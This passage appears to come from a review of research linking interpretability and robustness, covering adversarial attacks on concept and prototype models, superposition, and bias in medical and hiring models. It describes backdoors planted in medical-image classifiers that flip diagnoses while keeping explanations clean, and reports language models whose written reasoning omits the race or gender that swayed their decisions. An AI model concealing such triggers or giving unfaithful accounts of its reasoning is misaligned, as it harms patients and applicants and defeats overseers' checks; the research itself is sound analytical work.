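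This is good evidence for the stronger claim about robustness, that an interpretable model fails less even if nobody inspects it. The control is especially valuable because it had the same shape as the interpretable network and was still easy to attack, so passing information through only a few numbers doesn't explain the result.

But the control does not rule out the extra data as an explanation for the interpretable network's robustness. That network trained on concept labels for up to 5,000 snippets, while the opaque networks trained on fewer than 300 excerpts. Training on far more music may make a network harder to attack, whether or not its middle layer is interpretable. Hoedt and colleagues could test this by training an opaque network on the same snippets with labels unrelated to musical concepts, such as the year of recording. If that network resisted attacks equally well, the extra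 data would explain the robustness.

The test set is also small, with about 36 excerpts. A statistical test found a very clear difference between the interpretable network and each opaque one (*t* = 13.04 and 12.10, with 359 degrees of freedom). The degrees of freedom correspond to 36 excerpts in each of ten runs, counted as 360 separate observations. But the same excerpts recur in every run, so the data contain much less independent evidence than the test assumes. The difference in the chart is large enough that it probably isn't chance, but the *t* values overstate the strength of the evidence.

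A stronger attack could change the result. Hoedt and colleagues used one method, always starting from the unchanged excerpt, with a limit ε of 0.001 and a step size η of 0.002. Because each step is twice the limit, every value in the disturbance can only be +0.001 or −0.001 after a step, so the attack may keep jumping past the most damaging disturbance. They chose these settings by a search on separate data, but a thorough test would also use smaller steps, several random starting points, and disturbances computed on one network and tried on another. If the interpretable network's error then rose sharply, its apparent robustness would have been due to the weakness of the original attack.

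In practice, people could probably hear the disturbances, which were louder than ones that listeners in an earlier study had found moderately noticeable. Under attack, the networks also often predicted impossible values, far outside the range from 0 to 1. Clipping predictions to this range would limit every error to at most 1 and might shrink the difference between the networks.

### Why image tests disagree

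Hoedt and colleagues call for broader tests because they studied only one interpretable model and one task. Tests on images have produced conflicting results. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) introduced attacks that make a concept bottleneck model miss a concept or report one that is absent. The models were vulnerable, and adversarial training helped. But when Rasheed and colleagues attacked concept bottleneck models and standard image networks with several methods, the bottleneck models kept more of their accuracy than the standard networks did, especially after sequential training.

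Both findings can be true, because an attack can change the concept estimates without changing the answer. In the tension example, suppose an attack raises the dissonance estimate from 0.8 to 1 and the melodiousness estimate from 0.3 to 0.7. The tension is still 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.59. A researcher looking only at the answer would call the network robust, but a musician reading its explanation would think the piece is extremely dissonant and fairly melodious.

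In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to resolve the conflict by comparing a standard classifier with a concept bottleneck model built on the same underlying network. They used one dataset with 200 bird species and another with ten broad categories of objects and animals. To control exactly what changed, they tested the classifiers on artificial images from a generator, which can alter an image by shifting the numbers from which it draws the whole image or by switching individual concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, on or off.

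On the bird images, both kinds of change, at every strength, altered the concept bottleneck's predictions more often than the standard classifier's. Only the difference for switching five concepts at once remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On the ten-category images, the predictions of both classifiers almost never changed, so the test could not distinguish between them.

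Zhang and colleagues also calculated guarantees with a method called *randomized smoothing*. It adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a share *p*₁ of the results and the runner-up has *p*₂, then no change smaller than

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

can alter the most common answer. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.1, an answer that wins 90% to 10% is safe against any change smaller than 0.128. For shifts of the whole bird image, the standard classifier generally had larger safe distances than the concept bottleneck.

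Under deliberate attacks, however, the concept bottleneck resisted changes to the generator's starting numbers better than the standard classifier, but was worse at resisting attacks that switched concepts. The number of concepts also mattered, though not in a consistent direction. When many concepts switched on the ten-category images, the bottleneck changed slightly fewer answers than the standard classifier with 27 concepts (9.29% against 9.42%) and slightly more with 36 (3.11% against 2.65%).

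Some of the sensitivity to switched concepts may be desirable. If five of the features that identify a bird change, the picture may now show a different species, and a classifier that keeps its answer could be wrong. Zhang and colleagues count every changed answer as instability, so their results on concepts do not measure how often either classifier was wrong.

Their results also apply only to bottlenecks added to an already trained network. Hoedt and colleagues trained the whole network to predict concepts, so its earlier layers could become less sensitive. Adding a bottleneck afterwards does not change those layers. This could explain why the music network gained so much more, but nobody has tested both versions on the same task with the same attacks.

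Sridhar (2026) points out in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* that the concept layer also gives an attacker a short list of meaningful targets, such as the "irregular border" of a skin lesion, whose removal could make a cancer look harmless.

### A bird classifier with car prototypes

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) examined what happens when someone with access to a prototype network tampers with the network itself rather than its inputs.

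They started with ProtoViT, a recent prototype network, trained to recognise bird species. They then replaced its prototypes with patches from photographs of cars and retrained it briefly. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of bird species that the network had not been trained to recognise. They repeated this with three different underlying networks, with the following accuracy on new bird photographs:

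| Underlying network | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the most accurate underlying network, car parts worked as well as parts of other birds. One of the altered networks identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly by its eye's similarity to a car's headlight, a similarity it scored at 3.23 out of a possible 4. The same network also matched blue feathers with blue paintwork.

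The explanation in such a case is accurate in the sense Rudin asks for, because the network did compute a high similarity between the two patches and use it to choose the species. But it compared two lists of numbers from an opaque network, and a person looking at the two pictures has to guess what the lists have in common. When both pictures show wings, people can easily guess that the lists both represent wings, but they may be wrong. Baniecki and Biecek attribute this to confirmation bias, and people's tendency to trust explanations too much would make it worse.

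The experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the displayed prototypes make sense. It doesn't show that prototypes tell people nothing, or that the original network's prototypes, which are patches from its own training photographs, are misleading. Anyone who looked at the altered network's explanations would notice the cars. Prototypes from the wrong birds would be much harder to spot than headlights, and they lowered accuracy by only about two to five percentage points.

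The second experiment is more worrying for safety. Baniecki and Biecek added a *backdoor* to PIP-Net, another prototype network, so that a small mark in the corner of a medical image would reverse the diagnosis. One version classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, and another classified bone X-rays as normal or abnormal.

They tried two ways of concealing the backdoor. In the first, the mark changed the diagnosis but left the network's explanation much the same. In the second, the mark also changed the explanation to highlight other parts of the image that seemed to support the false diagnosis. The mark reversed 75–91% of diagnoses with the first method and 78–97% with the second, depending on the dataset and the underlying network. In the best case for the attacker, the mark reversed 97% of diagnoses while accuracy on ordinary skin images stayed at 87.6%, so a hospital that tested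 the network only on ordinary images would not detect the backdoor.

Inspecting the prototypes would not help the hospital either, because the images used to display them don't contain the mark. In some failed attempts, the explanation did highlight the mark, so inspecting explanations can catch a poorly executed attack.

These experiments count against the claim that inspecting a model reveals its faults, at least when somebody has deliberately hidden them. They may not apply to accidental shortcuts, such as relying on a ruler that often appears next to malignant lesions, because nobody is trying to hide those. They also do not show that prototype networks are easier to tamper with than opaque ones, since Baniecki and Biecek did not compare the two, and opaque networks can have backdoors too.

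Baniecki and Biecek think that concept bottleneck models would resist attacks better. People can check a concept labeled "hooked beak" against the photograph, so an attacker could not quietly replace it with a car part. Any shortcut that used a concept would also have a name. They did not test this by attacking such a model, and they knew of no study that had tried to plant a backdoor in one. The argument is plausible for tampering with the network, but the image tests give little reason to extend it to attacks on inputs.

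### Designs meant to achieve both goals

Some recent designs aim for both robustness and interpretability. Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, combined an ordinary image network with a second part that models how each class produces images and chooses the class that makes the given image most likely. Without adversarial training, the combined model kept more than 80% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, under an attack that brought ordinary networks below 20%.

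Zhao and colleagues attribute this to better interpretability, but under one of their measures, a model is more interpretable if an attacker needs a larger change to fool it, so a robust model is interpretable by definition. Their other measure is how much accuracy falls when the model is retrained without the pixels that a feature attribution ranks as most important. Neither measure tests whether a person can follow the model's computation, which runs through several layers of hundreds of units. The model may well be robust, but it provides little evidence about models that are interpretable in the sense usually meant in this debate.

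CAVE, a design by Pham, Jesslen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning*, aims at distribution shift instead of attacks. It builds on an earlier opaque classifier, NOVUM, which represents each class of object as a simple three-dimensional shape with thousands of feature lists spread over its surface. CAVE groups these into a small set of concepts for each class. To classify a photograph, it calculates

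score of a class = Σᵢ maxⱼ (*f*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ),

where *f*ᵢ is the feature list at location *i* in the photograph and *h*ⱼ is the class's *j*th concept. In other words, each location contributes its similarity to the best-matching concept. If a tree hides the front half of a car, the locations on the back half still contribute to the score for cars, which may be why this kind of model copes well with hidden parts.

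Pham and colleagues compared CAVE with several prototype networks and a concept bottleneck model on photographs of partly covered objects. CAVE had the best combination of accuracy and explanations that matched the object parts people had marked. Its concepts also stayed on the same part of an object more consistently in fog, under water and in unusual settings.

Much of this robustness comes from the three-dimensional design, since the opaque NOVUM was already robust. But Pham and colleagues report that CAVE is more robust than NOVUM, which suggests that reducing thousands of features to a few concepts helped. CAVE also uses ellipsoids where NOVUM used boxes, and the better shape may explain some of the improvement.

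The design also has drawbacks. NOVUM needs training photographs labelled with the direction each object faces, which are expensive to produce. CAVE can use another program's estimates of the direction instead, but then loses some accuracy, especially on shifted data. Its concepts also have no names, so, as with prototypes, people have to look at highlighted parts of photographs and decide what the network has matched.

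## Whether robustness and interpretability have a common cause

The music network resisted attacks better after its designers had trained it on concepts that people can name. Researchers have also found that training an image network only to resist attacks often makes it easier for people to recognise what the network responds to. If a single property makes ordinary networks both hard to interpret and easy to fool, removing it would improve both interpretability and robustness. One candidate is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap.

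### Training against attacks makes gradients readable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared the input gradients of ordinary image networks with those of adversarially trained ones. An *input gradient* describes how the network's error changes as each pixel changes slightly, and attackers use it to decide how to alter an image. Plotted as a picture, an ordinary network's gradient looked like random noise, while an adversarially trained network's traced edges and other details that people also find relevant.

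Tsipras and colleagues then allowed much larger changes to the images than those used in training. The images that fooled an ordinary network looked like noisy copies of the original. Those that fooled a robust network often looked like real examples of another class, so a person might have made the same mistake. They reason that people ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network that learns to ignore them too becomes more like human vision. They call these experiments only exploratory.

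Two years later, the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that claims of this kind still rested mostly on looking at pictures. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) replaced visual inspection with a measurement that compares a network's gradient with a separate estimate of the direction in which an image would become more typical of its kind. The match improved as networks became more robust, up to a moderate level of robustness, and then got worse. Some of the most robust networks were also less accurate, so they may have learned less about the images.

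An adversarially trained network is still opaque. Adversarial training improves one kind of post-hoc explanation, and perhaps only its appearance. Günther and colleagues proved that a person can learn something about other cases from a gradient if theслope can change only at a limited rate. A tidy picture of the gradient doesn't establish that this condition holds.

### Penalising steep gradients

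Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, started from the gradient itself. They trained networks to minimise

error + λ × (sum of the squared slopes of the error, one slope per pixel),

which discourages the network from reacting strongly to any small change. They tested it on handwritten digits, house numbers and a similar third dataset.

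The penalised networks were good at resisting attacks computed on other networks, and they generally did better than adversarially trained networks when the changes were large. But an attacker with access to a penalised network could still fool it by computing the attack on that network.

Ross and Doshi-Velez judged by eye that the penalised networks had more readable gradients, but say they cannot make a quantitative claim about this. In a pilot study, they showed 11 people images altered to make a network classify them as a particular wrong digit. For handwritten digits, people agreed with the penalised network's mistake in 16.4% of cases, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary network. For house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The differences in how often people found the mistakes unreasonable had *p*-values of 0.07 and 0.08, so they could be due to chance.

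In Ross and Doshi-Velez's pictures, adversarial training made gradients only slightly more readable, which seems to conflict with what Tsipras and colleagues saw a year later. The results may differ because Ross and Doshi-Velez trained against a weak, single-step attack, while Tsipras and colleagues used a stronger one with many steps.

A less interesting explanation could also account for the whole pattern. Attackers use the gradient to construct their attacks, and the pictures that people judged show the same gradient. A method that smooths the gradient could therefore improve both robustness and people's judgments of the pictures without making anything else about the network easier to understand.

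### Many weak clues

Tsipras and colleagues also propose a cause in the data. In a simple example, each image belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1, and has one strong clue whose sign matches the class 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak clues, each of which averages 0.03 in the direction of the right class and varies randomly by about 1.

Any single weak clue is nearly useless, but their random variation mostly cancels when a network averages all of them. The average is typically 0.03, give or take 0.01, so it has the right sign more than 99% of the time. A network trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak clues. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03, so the network is almost always wrong. A network that uses only the strong clue is still right 95% of the time.

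Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this example, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on ordinary data has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

Adversarial training makes the network rely on the strong clue instead of the weak ones. If strong clues also tend to be the ones that people notice, this would explain, without involving superposition, why robust networks have more readable gradients.

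### How overlaps add up

In the superposition account, the weakness comes from how the network stores information. A layer represents a feature, such as fur, as a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across its units. The *overlap* of two features is the dot product of their directions, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical.

A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles. It can still represent three features, say fur, wheels and water, by placing them 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair an overlap of −0.5. If a picture contains only fur, the reading is 1 for fur and −0.5 for the other two. The network can set negative readings to zero, which makes all three correct. If the picture contains both fur and wheels, the reading for each is only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The scheme therefore works well as long as features rarely appear together.

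It also makes the network hard to interpret. Each of the two units responds to at least two of the three features, so neither unit can be labeled with a single feature.

An attacker can exploit the overlaps by moving many features slightly at once. Take a target feature that overlaps 50 others by 0.1 each. If the attacker may move every feature by 0.05, the target's reading moves by

0.05 + 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.30,

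which is six times as much as without the overlaps. But if the attacker may only make a change whose total length is 0.05, the best strategy is to spend most of it on the target and a little on each of the others. The reading then moves by

0.05 × √(1 + 50 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.061.

The same overlaps multiply the first attack by 6 but the second by only 1.2. The first attacker can make a much larger total change, since moving 51 features by 0.05 each gives a total length of 0.36. Similarly, if the attacker's total change had a length of 0.06, the average of the 10,000 weak clues would move by only 0.0006.

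The calculation leaves out thresholds. Networks can learn to subtract a small amount from each reading to remove ordinary interference. A threshold of 0.1 would remove the second attack completely and leave 0.20 of the first. Real attackers can also change features only by changing pixels, so they may not be able to move every feature in the direction they want.

### Toy networks and one real one

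In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on toy networks, extending a design from Elhage and colleagues (2022). Each network must compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Researchers know the true features, so they can measure superposition directly, roughly as the number of features the network represents per unit.

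The first experiment varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared, from every example to one example in ten. Networks trained on rarer features represented more of them and were easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs.

They then tested the other direction by training the toy networks on a mixture of normal and attacked examples. For the same data, these networks were more robust and had less superposition. They were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so Gorton and Lewis conjectured that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number.

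Their attacks had a limit on total length, and overlaps help an attacker less under such a limit. Some amplification is still unavoidable. If the network gives all 100 features equal strength, a feature's squared overlaps with all 100, including the 1 for itself, must sum to at least 100/20 = 5 on average. An attacker can therefore multiply a typical reading by about √5, or 2.2, before thresholds.

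In a real network, nobody knows the true features. Researchers estimate them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. It has two parts:

1. An encoder turns the layer's activity *x* into a longer list of feature strengths *z*, most of them zero.
2. A decoder rebuilds the activity as the sum of each strength *z*ᵢ times that feature's direction *d*ᵢ.

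Training minimises the difference between the rebuilt activity and the original. To keep *z* sparse, the designer either adds a penalty on its total size or keeps only the few largest strengths.

Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders to versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since a network with fewer overlapping features is easier to decompose. They also found that a strong attack raised the number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, which is consistent with attacks working by slightly changing many features at once.

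The researchers had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 and see whether its robustness changed, so they could test only whether making it more robust affected superposition. Their evidence is also indirect, because they inferred lower superposition from better reconstructions of the network's activity. They could not think of another reason for the improvement, but the loss of weak clues could be one. If adversarial training makes a network discard thousands of these faint details, its activity becomes simpler and easier to reconstruct, whether or not the remaining features overlap less.

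### When robust training increases superposition

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training sometimes increases superposition. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition everywhere.

Their measure also starts with a sparse autoencoder. They calculate each feature's share *p*ᵢ of the total activity, then use these shares to calculate the number of "effective features".

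*F* = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

Superposition is *F* divided by the number of units. Four features with equal shares of the activity give *F* = 4, so a layer with two units has a superposition of 2. If one feature has 70% and the other three have 10% each, *F* falls to about 2.6 and superposition to 1.3.

They trained networks of several sizes on small images of digits, clothes and objects, with and without attacks. In tasks with two classes, adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features. With ten classes, it often reduced the number, by up to 60%. The change also depended on network size. Networks with a single layer of 8 units lost features in every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the deepest layers gained up to four times as many, but the gain disappeared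 when the network was a quarter as wide.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network becomes more robust by adding features if it has spare capacity and by dropping them if it doesn't. They acknowledge exceptions in which mild adversarial training increased the number of features but stronger training reduced it below the starting level.

The different measures could, in principle, explain the disagreement with Gorton and Lewis. In the example with four features, superposition fell from 2 to 1.3 although no direction had moved, because *F* depends on how evenly the network uses its features and not on the angles between them. The success of an attack does depend on the angles. Adversarial training could therefore reduce the harmful overlaps while spreading activity over more features, which Bereska and colleagues would record as an increase in superposition.

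However, the two kinds of measure mostly agree in toy networks. Bereska and colleagues compared their measure with the overlaps in 100 toy networks whose features they knew, and the correlation was 0.94 even when they calculated the measure only from the output of a sparse autoencoder. They did not check whether the agreement holds after adversarial training.

The choice of task may explain more. Gorton and Lewis's toy networks had five features for every unit, and their ResNet18 had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Bereska and colleagues trained their networks on ten categories. By their account, adversarial training should reduce the number of features in a network with a demanding task, which is what Gorton and Lewis found. The two sets of results may therefore be compatible, although applying both measures to the same networks would test this better.

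Even so, some networks became more robust while using more effective features per unit, which counts against the simple version of the hypothesis. Reducing that number cannot be the only route to robustness. It also cannot be the only reason robust networks are easier to read, unless the ones that gain features are no more readable. Bereska and colleagues did not measure readability.

### Attacks that follow the overlaps

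Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied which attacks succeed, as well as how many, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their toy network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into a few units and must output the class with the most evidence. Because the network is simple, they could calculate the most damaging change of a given length from the directions of the classes. The changes that a standard attack program found pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0 for random changes.

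They then varied the number of classes per unit and measured accuracy under attack:

| Units | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes also make the task harder, which could in theory explain the decline along each row. But ten classes in five units withstood attacks far better than eight classes in two units (87.2% against 11.1%), so how tightly the classes are packed seems to matter in itself. In another test, one class was kept at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class.

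The overlaps also help explain why an attack computed on one network often works on another. When the classes in the training data appeared independently, each toy network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks carried over. With strong correlations in the data, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks carried over.

The results for real images give less support to superposition as the main cause. Stevinson and colleagues trained image networks to sort small photographs into ten classes through a final bottleneck of 2 to 10 units. They used the overlaps to predict how each attack would affect the classes other than the original and the target, then compared the predictions with the actual effects.

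| Units in bottleneck | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With two units, the overlaps largely determined what the attacks did. This pattern almost disappeared with ten units, but the networks were still about as easy to fool. Giving every class its own unit removed most of the overlap in the last layer but raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points.

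Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and if that weakness is removed, the attack can exploit another. The remaining weakness could be superposition in earlier layers, which they did not remove, or something like the weak clues. This matters to anyone deciding whether to fund interpretability research for the sake of robustness, because untangling one layer may make that layer easier to read without making the network safer.

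### Features with a single meaning

Besides attacks, models also face noise and distribution shift. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether features with a single meaning are more robust to these. They took an image network trained by SimCLR, a common method that learns from unlabelled pictures, and compared its features with two kinds that are easier to interpret. The first kind was extracted from the same network by a sparse autoencoder. The second came from another network, trained almost identically but with a rule that no feature may be negative. This rule makes features sparse, so that each tends to respond to one kind of picture.

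They then froze the features and trained a simple linear classifier on them, after giving some of the training pictures a wrong label at random. On photographs in 100 categories, accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures was as follows:

| Wrong labels in training | SimCLR features | With sparse autoencoder | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
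| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

A model can learn from labels that are 90% wrong because the errors are spread over 99 categories, which leaves the right label about eleven times as common as any one wrong label.

Readable features thus hardly reduced accuracy with clean labels and improved it a lot with bad ones. They also did better when Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the test pictures or replaced photographs with sketches and stylised images, and their advantage grew with the noise. When the researchers adjusted the whole network on only a tenth of the labelled pictures, the non-negative version fitted the training pictures less closely but was 3.9 percentage points more accurate on new ones.

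This supports the claim that interpretable components fail less even if nobody inspects them, but the baselines don't rule out a simpler explanation. Sparse features give a classifier fewer ways to memorise wrong labels, which may help whether or not people can understand the features. A comparison with features that were equally sparse but mixed several meanings would distinguish between these explanations. Zhang and colleagues also count a feature as having a single meaning when the pictures that activate it mostly belong to one category. Such a feature nearly determines the correct label, so a classifier needs few correct labels to use it. The advantage might shrink in a task whose labels don't follow those categories.

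Their mathematical argument has a similar limit. They consider one unit and two features, and the task is to identify the larger feature. A single-meaning unit stores the first feature, and an overlapping unit stores the difference between the two. They prove that label noise blurs the classes faster for the overlapping unit. But the sign of the difference gives the right answer every time, so a classifier that found the right cut-off would still do better with the overlapping unit.

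Gorton and Lewis had no way to make the features of a real network, ResNet18, more distinct without training it on attacked images. Zhang and colleagues' non-negative network comes close to doing this, but they did not test any adversarial attacks. Running the same attacks on that network and its SimCLR counterpart would show whether more distinct features are enough to make a network harder to fool.

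## Using interpretability to find and remove shortcuts and bias

Inspecting a model helps people repair it only if they recognise its faults and removing those faults improves the model's decisions in new cases.

### Asthma in a pneumonia model

The best-known example began with a mid-1990s medical project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another model, made of readable rules, included a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

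Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain the origin of the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than others. The rule fit the records, but if hospitals had used it to decide whom to admit, they would have turned away patients with asthma, whose lower death rate depended on being admitted.

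The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned from these records that asthma lowers risk. They knew how to fix this, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell which similar patterns remained. For instance, if pregnant women also got unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. They chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same pattern about asthma, but with a single weight that people could change.

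Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model of the same family as the EBM on records from this project. It had 46 single-input terms and 10 pairwise ones. Its AUC on new patients was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as one of the model's 56 graphs. Caruana and colleagues write that a doctor can fix this by deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

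Suppose a patient's terms add up to −2.3 in log-odds, including −0.3 for asthma. The predicted risk of death is then 9.1%. Deleting the asthma term raises it to 11.9%, and changing the −0.3 to +0.3 raises it to 15.4%. The records are not enough to determine which figure is right, because they include few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care.

The other graphs showed two more suspicious terms that the original project had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. This is good evidence for reading a whole model, since people found possible faults they hadn't been looking for. But the graphs could not show whether this explanation was right. Predicted risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could only guess why. Their guesses included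 retirement, doctors treating the very old differently, and chance.

An ordinary accuracy test can't show that the repair worked either. The asthmatic patients in the test data went to intensive care too, so a model that treats asthma as protective will probably predict more accurately which of them die than the repaired model will, and an engineer who chose by test score would then keep the dangerous model.

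The story is often told as an argument for using interpretable models, but it also suggests using them to check the data for an opaque model. The readable rules revealed a problem with the data, and the researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned it too. A hospital could likewise train an EBM to find problems in its records, correct them, and then use a more accurate opaque model. The researchers' objection still applies, though, because a more accurate opaque model has presumably learned something the EBM did not, and some of that could be harmful.

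### Language models that screen job applicants

A large language model can't be read term by term, so in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) looked for bias by experiment and then tried to remove it by editing the model's internal activations.

Researchers gave language models real résumés from the information technology sector and asked whether to interview the applicant. Each résumé appeared with names that suggested a Black or white applicant, and a man or a woman. Only the name differed, so any systematic gap in interview rates came from it. Each prompt also contained one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

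With short, simple prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and the racial gap stayed below about 2 percentage points in four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

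Across all settings, the gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for some combinations of model, context and instruction. The gaps always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but removing it left them about as large.

When the commercial models had to reason in writing before deciding, the gap disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and again found no mention of either. If an employer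 passed such reasoning on to a rejected applicant, it would omit the factor that decided the case.

Developers have since replaced these commercial models, and newer ones may have smaller or different gaps. The results still show that a model can pass a fairness test in a simple setting, then fail when someone pastes in a page from a company website.

### Editing out race and gender

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. The edit uses the fact that changing an applicant's apparent race or gender tends to shift these numbers in a consistent direction. For each layer, it works as follows:

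1. Run texts about people from two groups through the model, and average the lists for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by how much that number typically varies. Rescale the result to length 1. This is the direction *u*.
3. Measure how far along *u* each group's average lies, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model is in use, replace every list *v* with *v′* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

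Suppose a layer had only two numbers, each with a typical variation of 1, and the group averages were (3, 4) and (0, 0). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 5 and 0 along this direction, and the midpoint is 2.5.

A résumé with one name produces (4, 2), which lies at 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. This is 1.5 above the midpoint of 2.5, so the edit subtracts 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (3.1, 0.8). With the other name, the same résumé produces (2.2, −0.4), which lies at 1. This is 1.5 below the midpoint, so the edit adds 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) and also gives (3.1, 0.8). Later layers receive the same numbers for both applicants, so they produce the same output. In a real model, a name also changes the numbers in other directions, so a small gap can remain.

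Setting the position along *u* to zero would also erase the difference. Karvonen and Marks tried this simpler edit first, but the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. Using the midpoint keeps the numbers closer to what later layers normally receive.

They calculated the directions for race and gender from short artificial scenarios, then applied the edit to real résumés at every layer and every position in the text. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

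The edit also worked on anonymous résumés that listed membership of an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory. Unedited models favoured the applicants from Howard and Morehouse, so hiding names would not have solved the problem.

To check whether the edit damaged the models' other abilities, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

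| Model | Score before edit | Score after edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

For three of the four models, the share of applicants they accepted in settings without bias changed little, by at most 1.8 percentage points.

All four are open models, which anyone can download and modify. An employer that uses a commercial model can't access its internal activity, so only the developer could make this edit. Karvonen and Marks therefore showed the bias in commercial models but removed it only from open ones. They also compared the edit mainly with prompts, so it is unclear whether it works better than retraining a model on balanced decisions.

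The edit requires little understanding of the model. The developer doesn't need to know how it weighs experience against education, but does need to know which groups to protect and to have example texts about them. Alcarva's corrections to credit models also removed a known bias without anyone examining how those models worked.

Equal interview rates for identical résumés are also only one notion of fairness. Real applicants' résumés differ, and if one group has shorter careers, an edited model may still select fewer of its members for interviews, just as the lender's formula favoured the group with longer job tenure. A model that picked applicants at random would also pass the test. The experiment covered only two racial groups and two genders, mostly without the detailed job descriptions that real screening would involve.

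### Deleting features

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) dealt with a shortcut that checking against the training labels could not expose. A classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so predicting gender gave the right answer for every training example. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.
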